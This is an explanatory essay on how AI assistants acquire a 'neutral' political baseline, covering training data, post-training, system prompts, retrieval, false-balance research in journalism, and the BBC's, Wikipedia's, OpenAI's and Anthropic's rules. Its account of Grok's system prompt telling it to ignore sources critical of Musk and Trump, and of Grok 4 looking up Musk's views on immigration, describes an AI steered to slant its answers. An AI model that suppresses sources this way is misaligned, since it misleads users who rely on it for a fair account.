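# Which sources and framings AI assistants treat as neutral

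## What a neutral baseline is and where an assistant's comes from

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok answer questions in ordinary language, including questions about politics and the news. Each runs on a large language model, a program that a developer first trains on huge amounts of text and then trains further to behave as an assistant. Many questions about the news have no agreed answer. When a user asks one without requesting a particular viewpoint, the assistant still has to rely on certain sources, present a certain range of positions and use certain wording. Together, these sources, positions and wording are its neutral baseline. The baseline is part of the assistant's default behavior, which is what it does when neither the user nor the business deploying it has given other instructions. "Neutral" describes the baseline's role in an answer, whether or not the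 baseline is fair.

Suppose a user asks whether the United States should let fewer people claim asylum at its southern border. The assistant could draw on government counts of border crossings, a think tank's estimate of costs, court records or newspaper reporting from a border town, and each would supply different facts. It also has to choose the two outermost positions it treats as legitimate, because it measures everything else against them. A yearly cap on claims looks moderate if those positions are "admit nobody" and "admit everyone who applies", but may look like one side's demand if they are the bills that the two main parties have put forward. The assistant must also choose a term for the people involved. "Illegal immigrants", "undocumented immigrants", "asylum seekers" and "migrants" can all refer to the same group, though each term emphasises a different aspect of their situation.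 This is framing, which means selecting some aspects of a matter and making them prominent. It favours one reading even when every fact is correct.

### Where the choices enter

Nobody makes these choices afresh for each answer. They build up over several stages, some of which developers control much more closely than others.

The earliest influence on an assistant's baseline is its training text. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled six datasets behind three open models, OLMo 3, Falcon2 and Pythia. Most documents had no detectable lean, but left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by ratios from about 1.7 to 6.3. The researchers then compared the stances in the text with the models' stances on 239 statements from European voting-advice quizzes, grouped into eight policy issues,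 and found an average correlation of 0.88. The link can still be loose. On migration, Pythia alone slightly favoured restrictive policy, although its training documents pointed the same way as those in the other datasets.

Each of those correlations rests on eight issues, and a correlation cannot show that different text would have produced a different model. Waight, Yang and colleagues tested this experimentally in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (2026). They gave Llama 2 13B, an open model from 2023, additional training on media that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. After training on as few as 6,400 documents, the model gave a more pro-government answer than the original in nearly 80 percent of comparisons when prompted in Chinese. A fairly small body of text can therefore change a model's political answers, at least in a model of that size.

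Later training teaches the model which answers to prefer. Developers show it example answers, or have people or other models compare answers and reward the better one. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) took survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers. They built training sets in which one group's answers made up from 0 to 100 percent of the total, in steps of ten, and trained three small open models on them. On questions covered in training, every training method exaggerated the imbalance. For example, a model trained on a set with 70 percent of one group's answers tended to give that group's answer more than 70 percent of the time. On other questions the models leaned the same way, but less. Further training on balanced data did not reliably remove a lean. A second round of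 imitating example answers could remove it, but training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers left the model close to where it had started.

These were multiple-choice answers, and written prose leaves more room to lean or hedge. Still, the result is in some tension with another finding by Ceron and colleagues. The example answers used to fine-tune OLMo 3 contained fewer political documents than its earlier training text, but the mix was more lopsided, with 6.3 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one. The direction of the model's stances was already visible before fine-tuning, so later training probably strengthened a lean more than it created one.

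Developers also write rules for this stage. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, contains defaults that users or developers can override. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists objectivity among the defaults that only an explicit instruction can change. According to Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), the company rewards its model Claude in training for treating political viewpoints with equal depth and includes an instruction to do so in every conversation on Claude.ai.

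Written rules leave much undecided, though. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turned the constitution that Anthropic publishes for Claude into 329 separately scored criteria and trained three open models on a weighted sum of the scores. When they raised the weight on conservative argument and lowered that on liberal argument by the same amount, all three models moved to the right, including on topics left out of the training. The constitution contains no such weights, so whoever applies a text like this has to supply them, knowingly or not. OpenAI met a related difficulty when it had a model rank answers according to the Model Spec. The ranking depends partly on which model is used, because the rules have gaps and earlier training on human preferences probably affects how a model fills them.

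The system prompt can change the baseline overnight. It is a set of standing instructions that the model reads before the conversation starts and that users usually do not see. In February 2025 the prompt for Grok, the assistant of Elon Musk's company xAI, included an instruction to ignore all sources that mention Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI removed the line after users spotted it and that a co-founder blamed an employee who had not asked for confirmation. That July, xAI edited the prompt again, and The New York Times tested the effect. By July 11 the updates had pushed Grok's answers further right on more than half the questions, according to the technology site The Decoder, but Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination, so the prompt had not fully overridden its training.

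A prompt can set the baseline for a single news story. In August 2026 the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted a passage from Claude Opus 5's prompt about US export controls that had led Anthropic to suspend two of its models that June. In the passage, Anthropic tells Claude to give a fair, accurate account without personal opinions, to look for newer information when it can search, and to refer users to Anthropic's own statement for more. Anthropic was a party to the events, so Claude is referring users to a participant's account. Willison has also concluded, based on Claude's own description of its instructions, that the prompts Anthropic publishes omit important parts, including the guidelines for web search and citation.

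Search guidelines matter because of retrieval, the step in which an assistant searches for documents and picks some to base its answer on. When Anthropic tested over 600 prompts about the 2026 US midterm elections, Claude Opus 4.7 searched the web on 92 percent of them and Sonnet 4.6 on 95 percent. In those cases, the ranking of the search results and the model's choice among them helped determine which sources the answer could use. Written rules don't guarantee which sources a model will pick. In July 2025, Grok 4's prompt called for sources "representing all parties and stakeholders" on contentious topics. When asked about US immigration policy, Grok 4 searched for Elon Musk's views on it, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by The Decoder.

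Publishers have some influence over both training text and retrieval. A website can post a file called robots.txt that asks crawlers, the programs that collect web pages automatically, to stay away. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared these files on about 3,200 reputable news sites and 490 misinformation sites, as rated by Media Bias/Fact Check. Sixty percent of the reputable sites asked at least one AI crawler to stay away, up from 23 percent in September 2023, compared with 9.1 percent of the misinformation sites. Crawlers can ignore the file, and the researchers did not measure what any model learned or cited, so this is evidence about access only. Licensing deals, by contrast, open one publisher's articles to one developer, so the range of journalism an assistant can draw on may depend on which publishers its developer has paid.

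### Rival rules for "neutral"

A developer who wants to set the baseline deliberately has to choose a rule, and different rules can give different baselines. The simplest is to give each side equal space. Developers can instead allocate space according to public opinion, or according to expert judgement and the weight of the evidence. They can also aim for the midpoint between the main political parties. Some developers test for equal treatment with paired prompts, which make the same request from two opposing political sides. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, propose defining the neutral answer as the one that both sides approve of equally, at the highest level they can share.

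These rules can produce very different answers. Suppose 60 percent of the public and 95 percent of the relevant experts accept a claim, and an answer has 200 words of argument to divide between the claim's supporters and opponents.

| Rule | Information it requires | Words for / against |
|---|---|---|
| Equal space | Which two positions count | 100 / 100 |
| Proportion to public opinion | A poll (60/40) | 120 / 80 |
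| Proportion to expert judgement | A survey of experts (95/5) | 190 / 10 |
| Midpoint between parties | The parties' current positions | No split; the rule picks a position |
| Equal treatment of mirrored requests | The answer to the opposite request | Any split, if the opposite request gets its mirror image |
| Equal approval | Ratings from both sides | Unknown until people rate some answers |

The opponents get 100 words, 80 or 10 depending on the rule, and a developer could defend any of these as neutral. Equal space risks false balance, which means presenting two positions as comparably supported when the evidence or the experts are heavily on one side. Proportional rules give each view space according to its support, an idea called due weight, but the developer has to decide whose support counts. The midpoint can shift when a party changes its demand, even if nothing about the border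 has changed. If one party wants to admit 100,000 people a year and the other 20,000, the midpoint is 60,000. If the second party changes its demand to zero, the midpoint drops to 50,000.

Few people defend public opinion as a complete baseline for neutrality. Stray and colleagues point out that researchers often compare models with the spread of human opinion without arguing that this spread is neutral. In *NewsBench*, Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026) object that polls are not a validated standard for judging news, and they instead use editorial standards from senior journalists, policy experts and intelligence professionals. But their panels must span a range of professional and intellectual perspectives, because confidence in the standards would collapse if the experts seemed to speak for one camp, so choosing the experts still requires a rule about balance. Journalists in many newsrooms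 would also argue over some of the resulting standards, such as the classification of Al Jazeera as state-controlled media and the BBC as editorially independent.

The rules can be combined, but the result is less precise. The definition in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), an audit of xAI's encyclopedia and Wikipedia, requires both proportional coverage of significant viewpoints and language that avoids judgement. When four language models scored texts against it, all four gave the same score to about a third of the Wikipedia texts and a seventh of the Grokipedia texts, although most of the remaining scores were only one step apart. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) replaces the single rule with a separate standard for each type of prompt, and the best verdict an answer can get is "approximate neutrality".

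### Whether neutrality is possible at all

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that no rule could make an AI completely neutral. Neutrality rests on values such as tolerance and civility, so adopting it favours some outlooks over others. Moderate views are also a political position, and staying silent favours whichever side is already stronger. Nobody can confirm that an answer is neutral, because its consequences are uncertain and the intentions behind it are hidden. There are also technical obstacles. People with views of their own produce the training text and the feedback, and a model that is balanced on average can still lean in a single answer because its output varies by chance.

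They propose eight ways to approximate neutrality, following the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that it can be a matter of degree. An assistant can refuse a question, give related information without answering directly, present all reasonable viewpoints, or label its answer as biased. A developer can have the system treat all users alike, have it mirror each user's own views, or publish its known biases. The eighth approach is for assistants with different leanings to coexist in the market. Every option has drawbacks. For example, refusal may keep people from learning their rights, and a survey of all viewpoints may tire readers and give weak positions undeserved credibility.

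The argument that perfect neutrality is impossible is stronger than the argument that an assistant can approximate it. An approximation has to be close to something, and if no neutral point exists, it is unclear what distance from it would mean. Treating all users alike and mirroring each user's views cannot both bring an assistant closer to the same ideal. A critic can still call an answer uneven if it gives one side three paragraphs and the other a single sentence, even without knowing where the centre lies. Some of the reasons given for why perfect neutrality is impossible are also weaker than they look. If the consequences of an answer are too uncertain to judge, it is hard to be sure that silence helps the stronger side. Chance variation is a reason to test many answers, but it does not show that their average must favour one side.

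Fisher and colleagues also tried their scheme on four models that newer ones have since replaced: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek's R1. On questions of political opinion, GPT-4o presented several viewpoints in 99.3 percent of its answers, while R1 took a side without flagging it in 20.8 percent. GPT-4o also assigned the labels, and a human check on a small sample found 75 percent agreement, so small differences between models mean little. The scores also depend on what the researchers had decided beforehand was open to debate. For questions based on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, they treated a direct answer as correct. Claude presented several viewpoints in 68.8 percent of its answers to these questions, and these counted as misses. Someone who considers these rights open to debate would have counted those answers as correct.

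### Disputes of fact and disputes of value

How much the choice of rule matters depends on the kind of dispute. Evidence can in principle settle a dispute of fact, such as whether immigrants commit more crimes than people born in the country. A dispute of value concerns what matters or what someone ought to do, such as how many immigrants to admit. Stray and colleagues apply equal approval only to disputes of value, so they ask people whether they favour carbon taxes but not whether climate change is happening.

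The rules diverge most on facts, because experts can be nearly unanimous while the public is split. In the invented example, supporters of the claim get 190 words under the expert rule and 120 under the public one. If the public leaned 60 to 40 against the claim, they would get 80 under the public rule. The expert rule offers little guidance on questions of value, since knowing a lot about migration does not entitle anyone to decide how much of it a country should want. On those questions, the public rule often gives nearly the same result as equal space. If the public is divided 52 to 48, the two sides get 104 and 96 words, a difference few readers would notice.

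In *AI's Political Architecture*, the political scientist Andrew Hall recommends that assistants lay out the main perspectives when a question turns on competing values, and state the answer when the evidence is overwhelming. Some questions are hard to sort this way. In February 2024 a user asked Google's Gemini whether Elon Musk tweeting memes or Hitler had done more harm to society, and Gemini left it to each individual to decide. Weighing harms involves values, yet Hall treats the reply as an obvious failure, and so did Google, which quickly fixed it. In this case, how widely people agree on the answer mattered more than whether the question involved values.

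Many news questions involve disputes about both facts and values. Whether there is a "crisis" at the border depends on how many people are crossing, which officials can count, and on how many crossings a country should tolerate, which is a value judgment. An assistant that replies only with the official count treats the whole question as factual, while one that replies only that views differ treats even the count as a matter of opinion.

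## False balance in journalism and what studies of it found

Journalists had to choose sources, positions and wording long before AI assistants did. For much of the twentieth century, American newspapers handled disputes by quoting someone from each of two sides and letting readers judge. In *Objectivity as Strategic Ritual* (1972), the sociologist Gaye Tuchman explained that such routines appeal to reporters because of the risks of the job. Reporters work to deadlines, and a mistake can bring a libel suit or a reprimand from an editor. Quoting other people lets them say that the opinions in the story are not their own. In one of Tuchman's examples, a senator claims the country is falling behind in missiles. The reporter can't check this before deadline, but can confirm that the senator said it and find an official who disputes it. Both quotations will be accurate, whoever is right about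 the missiles. Tuchman called this a ritual because it protects the reporter whether or not it brings the story closer to the truth.

The rule of balance only works once someone has decided that a dispute has two sides worth quoting. The media scholar Daniel Hallin described that decision in *The Uncensored War*, a 1986 book about coverage of the Vietnam War, by sorting views into three spheres. In the sphere of consensus, journalists assume that everyone agrees and see no need to quote an opponent. In the sphere of legitimate controversy, they quote both sides of disputes they think reasonable people have, such as those between the main political parties. They ignore views in the sphere of deviance or report them only to reject them.

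The journalism professor Jay Rosen (2009) draws the model as a doughnut, with consensus in the hole and deviance outside the ring. Rosen argues that sorting views is a political act, and that journalists are hard to argue with about it because they don't know they are doing it. Views can also change spheres without any new discovery. Most American newsrooms once treated same-sex marriage as a fringe demand, later as a debate with two sides, and many now treat it as settled. An AI assistant also places a claim in the sphere of legitimate controversy when it lists arguments for and against it, and in the sphere of consensus when it simply states the claim.

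### Global warming in the newspapers

The best-known evidence that balance can mislead comes from coverage of climate change. Boykoff and Boykoff (2004), in *Balance as bias*, searched the New York Times, Washington Post, Los Angeles Times and Wall Street Journal for news articles mentioning "global warming" between 1988 and 2002. They left out editorials, columns and letters, found 3,543 articles and analysed a sample of 636. Of these, 340 dealt with whether humans were contributing to the warming. The researchers put each one into one of four groups:

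| How the article treated the human contribution | Share of the 340 articles |
|---|---|
| Presented only the case for it | 5.88% |
| Presented both sides but emphasised the case for it | 35.29% |
| Gave both sides roughly equal attention | 52.65% |
| Presented both sides but emphasised doubt | 6.18% |

The balanced group contains 179 articles, just over half of those that addressed the question and 28 percent of the full sample.

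Boykoff and Boykoff compared this coverage with the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. In 1988 and 1989, most articles emphasised the human contribution, as scientists did. In every year from 1990 on, the share of balanced articles differed significantly from the scientific consensus. They attributed the change to the growing politics around the issue and to a small group of sceptics whom reporters could now quote. They also cited an earlier description of balance as "a surrogate for validity checks" for reporters who lack the time or expertise to judge a claim.

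But the scientific consensus changed over these years. In its 1990 report, the IPCC said the warming observed so far could be largely natural. It first found a discernible human influence in its second report, completed in 1995. An evenly split article from 2001 was therefore much further from the science than one from 1991, even though both fall into the same group.

A second part of the study is more open to dispute. Of 367 articles about what to do, 78.2 percent gave roughly equal attention to different courses of action, from cautious and voluntary to urgent and mandatory. Boykoff and Boykoff counted this as bias too, because they thought scientists generally agreed that governments had to impose mandatory measures immediately. Inkstain's blog post *Boykoff revisited* (2008) accepts that newspapers misrepresented the science but objects that the study mixes scientific findings with judgments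 about what ought to be done. The objection seems right, because whether to compel people to emit less is partly a question of values, on which climate scientists have no special authority.

A follow-up by Maxwell Boykoff found that the share of US newspaper articles covering climate science even-handedly fell from more than a third in 2003 to about 3 percent in 2006. Brüggemann and Engesser (2017) cite that result in *Beyond false balance*, a larger study of 936 articles from 2011 and 2012 in 25 news outlets in Germany, India, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. They checked each article against four statements: the world is warming, humans are the main cause, the effects are dangerous and emissions need to fall. Only 2 to 4 percent of articles challenged any given statement.

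Yet almost one article in five mentioned or quoted people who reject the consensus, and over 69 percent of those articles portrayed them negatively. Brüggemann and Engesser call this dismissive quotation. One Guardian blog post, for example, quoted a sceptical member of parliament after pointing out that only three members had voted against the climate bill, while 600 had voted for it. Writers who sympathised with the sceptics tended to make the argument themselves and quote nobody, but only 11 articles portrayed sceptics positively, so the evidence for this pattern is weak. Among the 62 journalists the researchers also surveyed, those who thought sceptics deserved an equal voice did not quote them more often than the others did.

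Left-leaning papers quoted sceptics more often than right-leaning ones, mostly to reject their views, so a count of quotations would have given the wrong picture. Averages can also mislead, because one Daily Telegraph columnist, Christopher Booker, wrote 48 percent of the 77 British articles that challenged the consensus. The sample left out anyone who had published fewer than two articles on the subject, so the findings apply more to regular climate writers than to general reporters who cover a heat wave once a year.

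McAllister and colleagues (2021) covered a longer period in *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?*, examining 4,856 articles published between 2005 and 2019 in 17 newspapers from five English-speaking countries. About 90 percent of the articles represented climate science accurately, according to Cosmos' *Media coverage of climate change is becoming less biased*, although some conservative papers were less accurate. In Britain, the figure was 95 percent for the Guardian and its Sunday sister paper and 81.4 percent for the Telegraph titles.

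Since then, much of the argument in newspapers has moved to policy. *Record opposition to climate action in UK national newspapers in 2025* (Brooker, 2026) reports, using figures compiled by the website Carbon Brief, that nearly 100 editorials in British national papers opposed more climate action that year, more than double the number that supported it. It was the first time in 15 years of counting that opposing editorials had outnumbered supporting ones, and the papers did not deny that the climate was changing. The sociologist Rachel Wetts has found that opponents of climate action get about twice as much airtime as its supporters. In Popular Science's *Major news outlets are handing the mic to big business*, Wetts calls this a sign that false balance is "alive and well". Two-to-one coverage may well be unfair, but the scientific consensus on warming can't be used to show that, because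 the consensus does not settle which policy is right.

### What balanced quotations do to readers

Content studies like these don't show how readers interpreted what newspapers printed. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested this under conditions that should have made readers hard to mislead. Every participant saw exactly how many experts were on each side. Some also read one comment from each side, and Koehler told them how he had picked the comments.

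The first three studies, with about 200 to 300 participants each, used film reviews. Participants saw how many critics had given a film a positive, mixed or negative review, and estimated its overall score out of 100. Critics had largely agreed in praising five of the ten films and were divided or lukewarm about the other five. Participants who also read excerpts from the most positive and most negative reviews distinguished less sharply between the two groups of films. The effect was fairly small in two of the studies, at 0.29 and 0.35 standard deviations. It was 0.59 in the third, where participants had to rate each excerpt and so could not skip it. Koehler suggests that quotations could have more influence in ordinary news, where they tend to attract more attention than a passing mention of what most experts think.

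A fourth study used real answers from a panel of leading economists. Each of 393 participants saw one of four statements with the percentages of economists who agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. The economists largely agreed on two statements. For example, 93 percent agreed that a carbon tax would be a cheaper way to cut emissions than fuel-economy rules for cars, and 2 percent disagreed. They were divided on the other two. On one of these, 38 percent thought a higher federal minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs, and 36 percent disagreed.

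Adding one comment from each side made participants see less agreement on the statements that most economists accepted, but changed little on the other two. It also made them less inclined to think that economists agreed enough on the high-consensus statements to guide government policy. The percentages were on the same screen throughout. When Koehler asked participants how many of 20 additional economists would agree, the comments' effect was too small to be statistically reliable. So participants probably understood the figures, but seeing two people contradict each other still gave them a stronger sense of disagreement.

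Koehler avoided topics on which people hold strong views, but Megan Imundo and David Rapp studied climate change in *When Fairness Is Flawed* (2021). In three experiments, participants saw claims dismissing climate change, either alone or paired with arguments from climate scientists. The dismissive claims lowered participants' estimates of how much experts agree, even when paired with a scientist's view. It made no difference whether the person dismissing climate change had any expertise. The drop disappeared if participants then read a statement about the broad expert consensus, and some of their beliefs and perceptions moved closer to that consensus. According to Northwestern University's *The Dangers of 'Balanced' Climate Change Reporting* (2021), the researchers think such statements could let journalists include fringe voices without making a settled question look open.

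Koehler's participants were misled even though they had precise figures, while in Imundo and Rapp's experiments a general statement about the consensus was enough to correct the impression. The order of the information probably doesn't explain this, because perceived agreement in Koehler's economics study did not depend on whether the figures came before or after the comments. Both results can be true, because Koehler compared his readers with people who had seen the figures and no quotations. Readers can learn from a statement about the consensus and still learn less than they would have without a dissenting quotation beside it. Neither study tested AI answers. If the same holds for them, adding "most experts disagree" to two equally long paragraphs would correct part of the false impression, but perhaps not all of it.

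Koehler also suggests showing comments in proportion to the number of experts who hold each view, though he did not test this. Readers might then see comments from nine economists on one side and one on the other, instead of one from each. A news story rarely has room for ten quotations, but an assistant could apply the same idea by varying how much space it gives each view.

### How the BBC changed its rule

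In 2011 the geneticist Steve Jones reviewed the BBC's science coverage for the BBC Trust, then the broadcaster's governing body. He thought the coverage was generally good, but found that some programmes applied the impartiality rules too rigidly and gave marginal opinions too much attention, including on climate change. He illustrated the problem with an imagined programme in which a mathematician says that two and two make four, an activist insists on five, and the presenter concludes that the answer is probably about 4.5 and that the debate goes on.

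The BBC began running workshops for its journalists. In 2014 the Trust told them, in words Koehler quotes, to try to establish "where the weight of scientific agreement may be found" and to make that clear to audiences. But the old habit persisted. In August 2017 Nigel Lawson, a former chancellor and prominent climate sceptic, said on the BBC's main morning radio programme that average global temperatures had fallen slightly over the previous ten years. The claim was false, and the broadcasting regulator Ofcom ruled the following year that the programme had broken its rules by not challenging him.

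In September 2018 Carbon Brief published guidance that Fran Unsworth, the BBC's director of news, had sent to staff. Unsworth admitted that the BBC got its climate coverage wrong too often. She told journalists that they did not need to include someone who denied climate change to be impartial, just as they would not invite a guest to deny the result of a football match. Sceptics could still take part in debates about how fast the climate would change or what governments should do. The guidance separated two questions that Boykoff and Boykoff had treated as one.

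The BBC's general standard is "due impartiality", which means impartiality that is adequate and appropriate to the subject. A programme therefore need not give every view the same time or stay neutral between a well-supported claim and a baseless one. Under the 2019 edition of the BBC's guidelines, journalists were to report a broad consensus and give it due weight, but avoid a tone that treated received wisdom as self-evident. The guidelines give no figure for how strong a consensus must be before an opponent loses the right to a reply, so editors have to decide.

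### Due weight on Wikipedia

Wikipedia has the most detailed written version of due weight, and some AI developers' rules resemble it. Its neutral point of view policy requires articles to represent the significant views found in reliable sources, in proportion to their prominence in those sources. A view's popularity among the public or Wikipedia editors does not count. In 2003 the site's co-founder Jimmy Wales proposed a test that the policy still includes. If most experts hold a view, an editor should easily find it in standard reference works. If a significant minority holds it, the editor should be able to name prominent supporters. A view held by only a tiny minority does not belong in the encyclopedia, except perhaps in an article about the view itself. Wikipedia therefore describes modern flat-Earth believers in a separate article but leaves them out of its article on the Earth.

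The policy gives editors a procedure, but much of their argument then shifts from views to sources. An editor who gets a newspaper classed as unreliable also reduces the weight given to opinions that appear mainly in it. Volunteers settle these disputes in public discussions and keep a list of sources rated from generally reliable to deprecated. Editors should almost never cite a deprecated source. In 2017, volunteers effectively banned the Daily Mail as a source for most purposes, citing poor fact-checking and invented stories.

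Larry Sanger, Wikipedia's other co-founder, argues that the list excludes much of the conservative press and so gives a political slant to every article that correctly follows the policy. In 2025 he called on Wikipedia to abolish its source blacklists and allow competing articles on the same subject. Similar complaints helped motivate Elon Musk's rival encyclopedia, Grokipedia. Defenders of the list reply that editors judge publishers by their record of checking facts and correcting errors, whatever their politics. They can point out that editors have also deprecated the left-wing site Occupy Democrats, and that anyone can read the discussions and request a new one.

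Sanger's complaint is harder to dismiss because Wikipedia editors don't rate sources only on their records of accuracy. The guidelines also count it in a source's favour if other reliable sources use it. This is sensible up to a point, since professionals tend to know whose work they can trust, but it is also partly circular. Publications that cite one another will look reliable by this measure, while a publication outside the group won't, even if it makes no more mistakes. Proportional coverage therefore inherits any bias in the choice of sources, however carefully editors measure the proportions, though the circularity doesn't show that any particular rating is wrong.

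### When the minority view gains support

Critics of due weight have a more basic worry that a charge of false balance can exclude a view that later turns out to deserve a place in the debate. Soon after Boykoff and Boykoff's study appeared, the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Journalistic Balancing Act?* called the study a case for censorship in favour of special interests. The institute was not a neutral party, since Boykoff and Boykoff had named it among the industry lobby groups that shaped US climate policy. Still, the worry has a basis in history. For decades, most geologists rejected the idea that continents move, and a strict rule of due weight would have given it very little space until they accepted it.

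The origin of Covid-19 is a harder test, because the reversal took little more than a year and the question remains open. In February 2020, 27 scientists published a statement in *The Lancet* condemning "conspiracy theories" that the virus did not have a natural origin. A month later, five researchers wrote in *Nature Medicine* that they did not believe any laboratory-based scenario was plausible. Many journalists then treated the laboratory leak theory as plainly false, placing it in Hallin's sphere of deviance. The Washington Post reported that Senator Tom Cotton was repeating a conspiracy theory that experts had already debunked. For several months in 2021, Facebook removed posts claiming that the virus was man-made.

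In May 2021, 18 scientists wrote in *Science* that a laboratory accident and a natural spillover from animals both remained viable explanations. Facebook dropped its ban that month, and the Post corrected its article. American intelligence agencies have since disagreed. The FBI favours a laboratory origin with moderate confidence, and the Department of Energy and the CIA with low confidence, while several other agencies lean towards a natural origin. In June 2025 a World Health Organization expert group concluded that the available evidence pointed towards a spillover from animals, but said it could not rule out a laboratory leak without data that China had not shared.

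Defenders of due weight can answer that journalists misapplied the rule. A statement with 27 signatures doesn't show what the whole field thinks, and one of its organisers, Peter Daszak, ran a group that had funded work at the Wuhan laboratory in question. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute surveyed 168 experts for a study published in 2024, and on average they put the probability of a natural origin at 77 percent and that of a research accident at 21 percent. An answer that divided 200 words of argument according to those averages would give the accident about 42 words, which is well short of equal space but far more than a dismissal. Many reports also failed to distinguish the claim that the virus was a deliberately engineered weapon from the claim that a natural virus had escaped by accident. The evidence against the first was much stronger, so a reporter who rejected both gave the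 second less weight than it was due. The laboratory theory has gained support, which is enough to show that leaving it out was a mistake but not that it is true.

These answers are fair, but most of them rely on hindsight. An editor in March 2020 had no survey to consult, but did have a statement in one leading medical journal and an analysis in another, the kind of sources that an editor following the rule would trust. Due weight is therefore much safer to apply to climate change, where the consensus rests on decades of work by many independent groups, than to a weeks-old event that only a few experts have discussed in public. On a new question, an editor can at least report how much is known about what experts think. If the Post had written that most virologists who had commented publicly thought a laboratory origin unlikely, it would not have needed a correction.

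## How developers define balance and test for it

The BBC and Wikipedia wrote their rules of balance for human editors. AI developers now write similar rules for models. OpenAI has published its rules in its Model Spec, Anthropic in its constitution for Claude, and xAI in Grok's system prompts. OpenAI and Anthropic have also published tests of political balance, in which a language model grades the answers of other models and sometimes its own.

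### The attention rule in OpenAI's Model Spec

In the February 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) set different rules for factual and moral questions. On factual questions, such as whether the Earth is flat, the model should emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. On moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should describe laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. OpenAI made an exception for fundamental violations of human rights, so the model should say clearly that genocide and slavery are wrong.

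Many topics in the news have several sides and fit neither category neatly. For these, OpenAI told the model to describe significant views fairly, particularly those that reliable sources support, and to present the strongest arguments for each. The model should also "allocate attention proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support". This is a looser form of due weight than Wikipedia's, which excludes public opinion. OpenAI did not specify whose acceptance counts, or how much acceptance matters compared with evidence.

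The Spec also warns against "false neutrality" on questions with no moral ambiguity or valid opposing view. If a user asks whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, the model should just say yes. In OpenAI's harder example, a user asks for a one-word answer on whether it would be okay to misgender one person to stop a nuclear war. The approved answer is "Yes", and a reply about how complex the question is counts as a violation. Even this example is easy in one respect, because very few people would choose the war. The examples are less useful for a claim that nearly all experts accept and half the public rejects, which is where false balance does the most harm.

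OpenAI rules out silence as a way of staying neutral. Under the Spec, refusing to discuss a polarising topic is a form of agenda because it endorses the status quo. Fisher and colleagues make a similar argument, that silence favours the stronger side. The Spec also rules out changing the subject, such as answering a request for the story of Tiananmen Square by describing the square's monuments and national celebrations but leaving out the 1989 massacre.

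One of OpenAI's sample answers shows how hard the attention rule is to apply. A user asks whether taxes on the wealthy should go up, and the approved answer spends 54 words on the benefits and then 64 on the drawbacks. Supporters of an increase could object to that word count, which is nearly equal although 58 percent of Americans told the Pew Research Center in early 2025 that they wanted higher tax rates on household incomes above $400,000. Opponents could object to the attribution, because the answer presents it as fact that higher taxes can raise significant revenue but attributes the worry about investment and growth to "opponents".

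By the October 27, 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) had changed some of the text around the attention rule but not the rule itself. The model may now explain that a theory or practice has no factual support, but should not offer "blanket condemnation" or try to persuade the user. It should also give context and show respect when describing less mainstream political, religious or cultural traditions. OpenAI's example is the jirga, a council of elders that settles disputes in parts of Afghanistan and Pakistan. The approved answer mentions both the value that communities place on jirgas and criticism of some rulings on human rights grounds. An answer suggesting that modern courts should replace jirgas is a violation. The addition is meant to make the model fair to unfamiliar institutions, but it treats jirgas as outside the mainstream, even though they are mainstream in much of rural Afghanistan.

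The largest change concerns who may change the model's default. Users and businesses can still override the objectivity default, sometimes without the user knowing, but the October text restricts this in ChatGPT itself. There, the model must not let third-party customization introduce biases or omissions that could undermine users' ability to form informed opinions. The text makes an exception for OpenAI's compliance with local laws, so a government could still require a different default. In March 2026 OpenAI described a further commitment never to intentionally compromise objectivity through its own system messages in ChatGPT.

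OpenAI updated the Spec again on August 18, 2026, to clarify how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes*. The change matters for political questions because many of them contain a premise that only one side accepts. The notes on this update and on one from December 2025 mention no change to the attention rule.

### What Anthropic and xAI tell their models

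*Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists the behaviors Anthropic considers ideal. Claude should not volunteer political opinions, should stay accurate and comprehensive on any topic, and should use neutral rather than loaded terms where it can. If a user asks for the best case for a viewpoint, Claude should usually provide it. Anthropic wants these descriptions to pass an "ideological Turing test", the economist Bryan Caplan's term for describing a view so well that its holders would recognise it as their own. Claude should also try to represent several perspectives where "empirical or moral consensus" is lacking.

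Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude keeps most of this list as defaults. It compares Claude to professionals who deal with the public and mostly keep their politics to themselves. If asked about abortion, Claude can go through the arguments, but by default it should not share its own opinion. A business can change some of these defaults, for example to have Claude give one-sided arguments for debate practice. In a passage on honesty, Anthropic also asks Claude to base its confidence on evidence and sound reasoning, even when this means disagreeing with official scientific or government bodies.

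Anthropic's rule depends on a threshold, while OpenAI's depends on proportions. If 95 percent of experts accept a claim, OpenAI's rule gives the other 5 percent a small part of the answer. Anthropic's rule requires someone to decide whether 95 percent is a consensus. If it is, Claude doesn't have to mention the minority view. If it isn't, Claude should present more than one view, but the rule doesn't set how much space each gets. Neither company has published a cutoff, and any particular number would be hard to defend.

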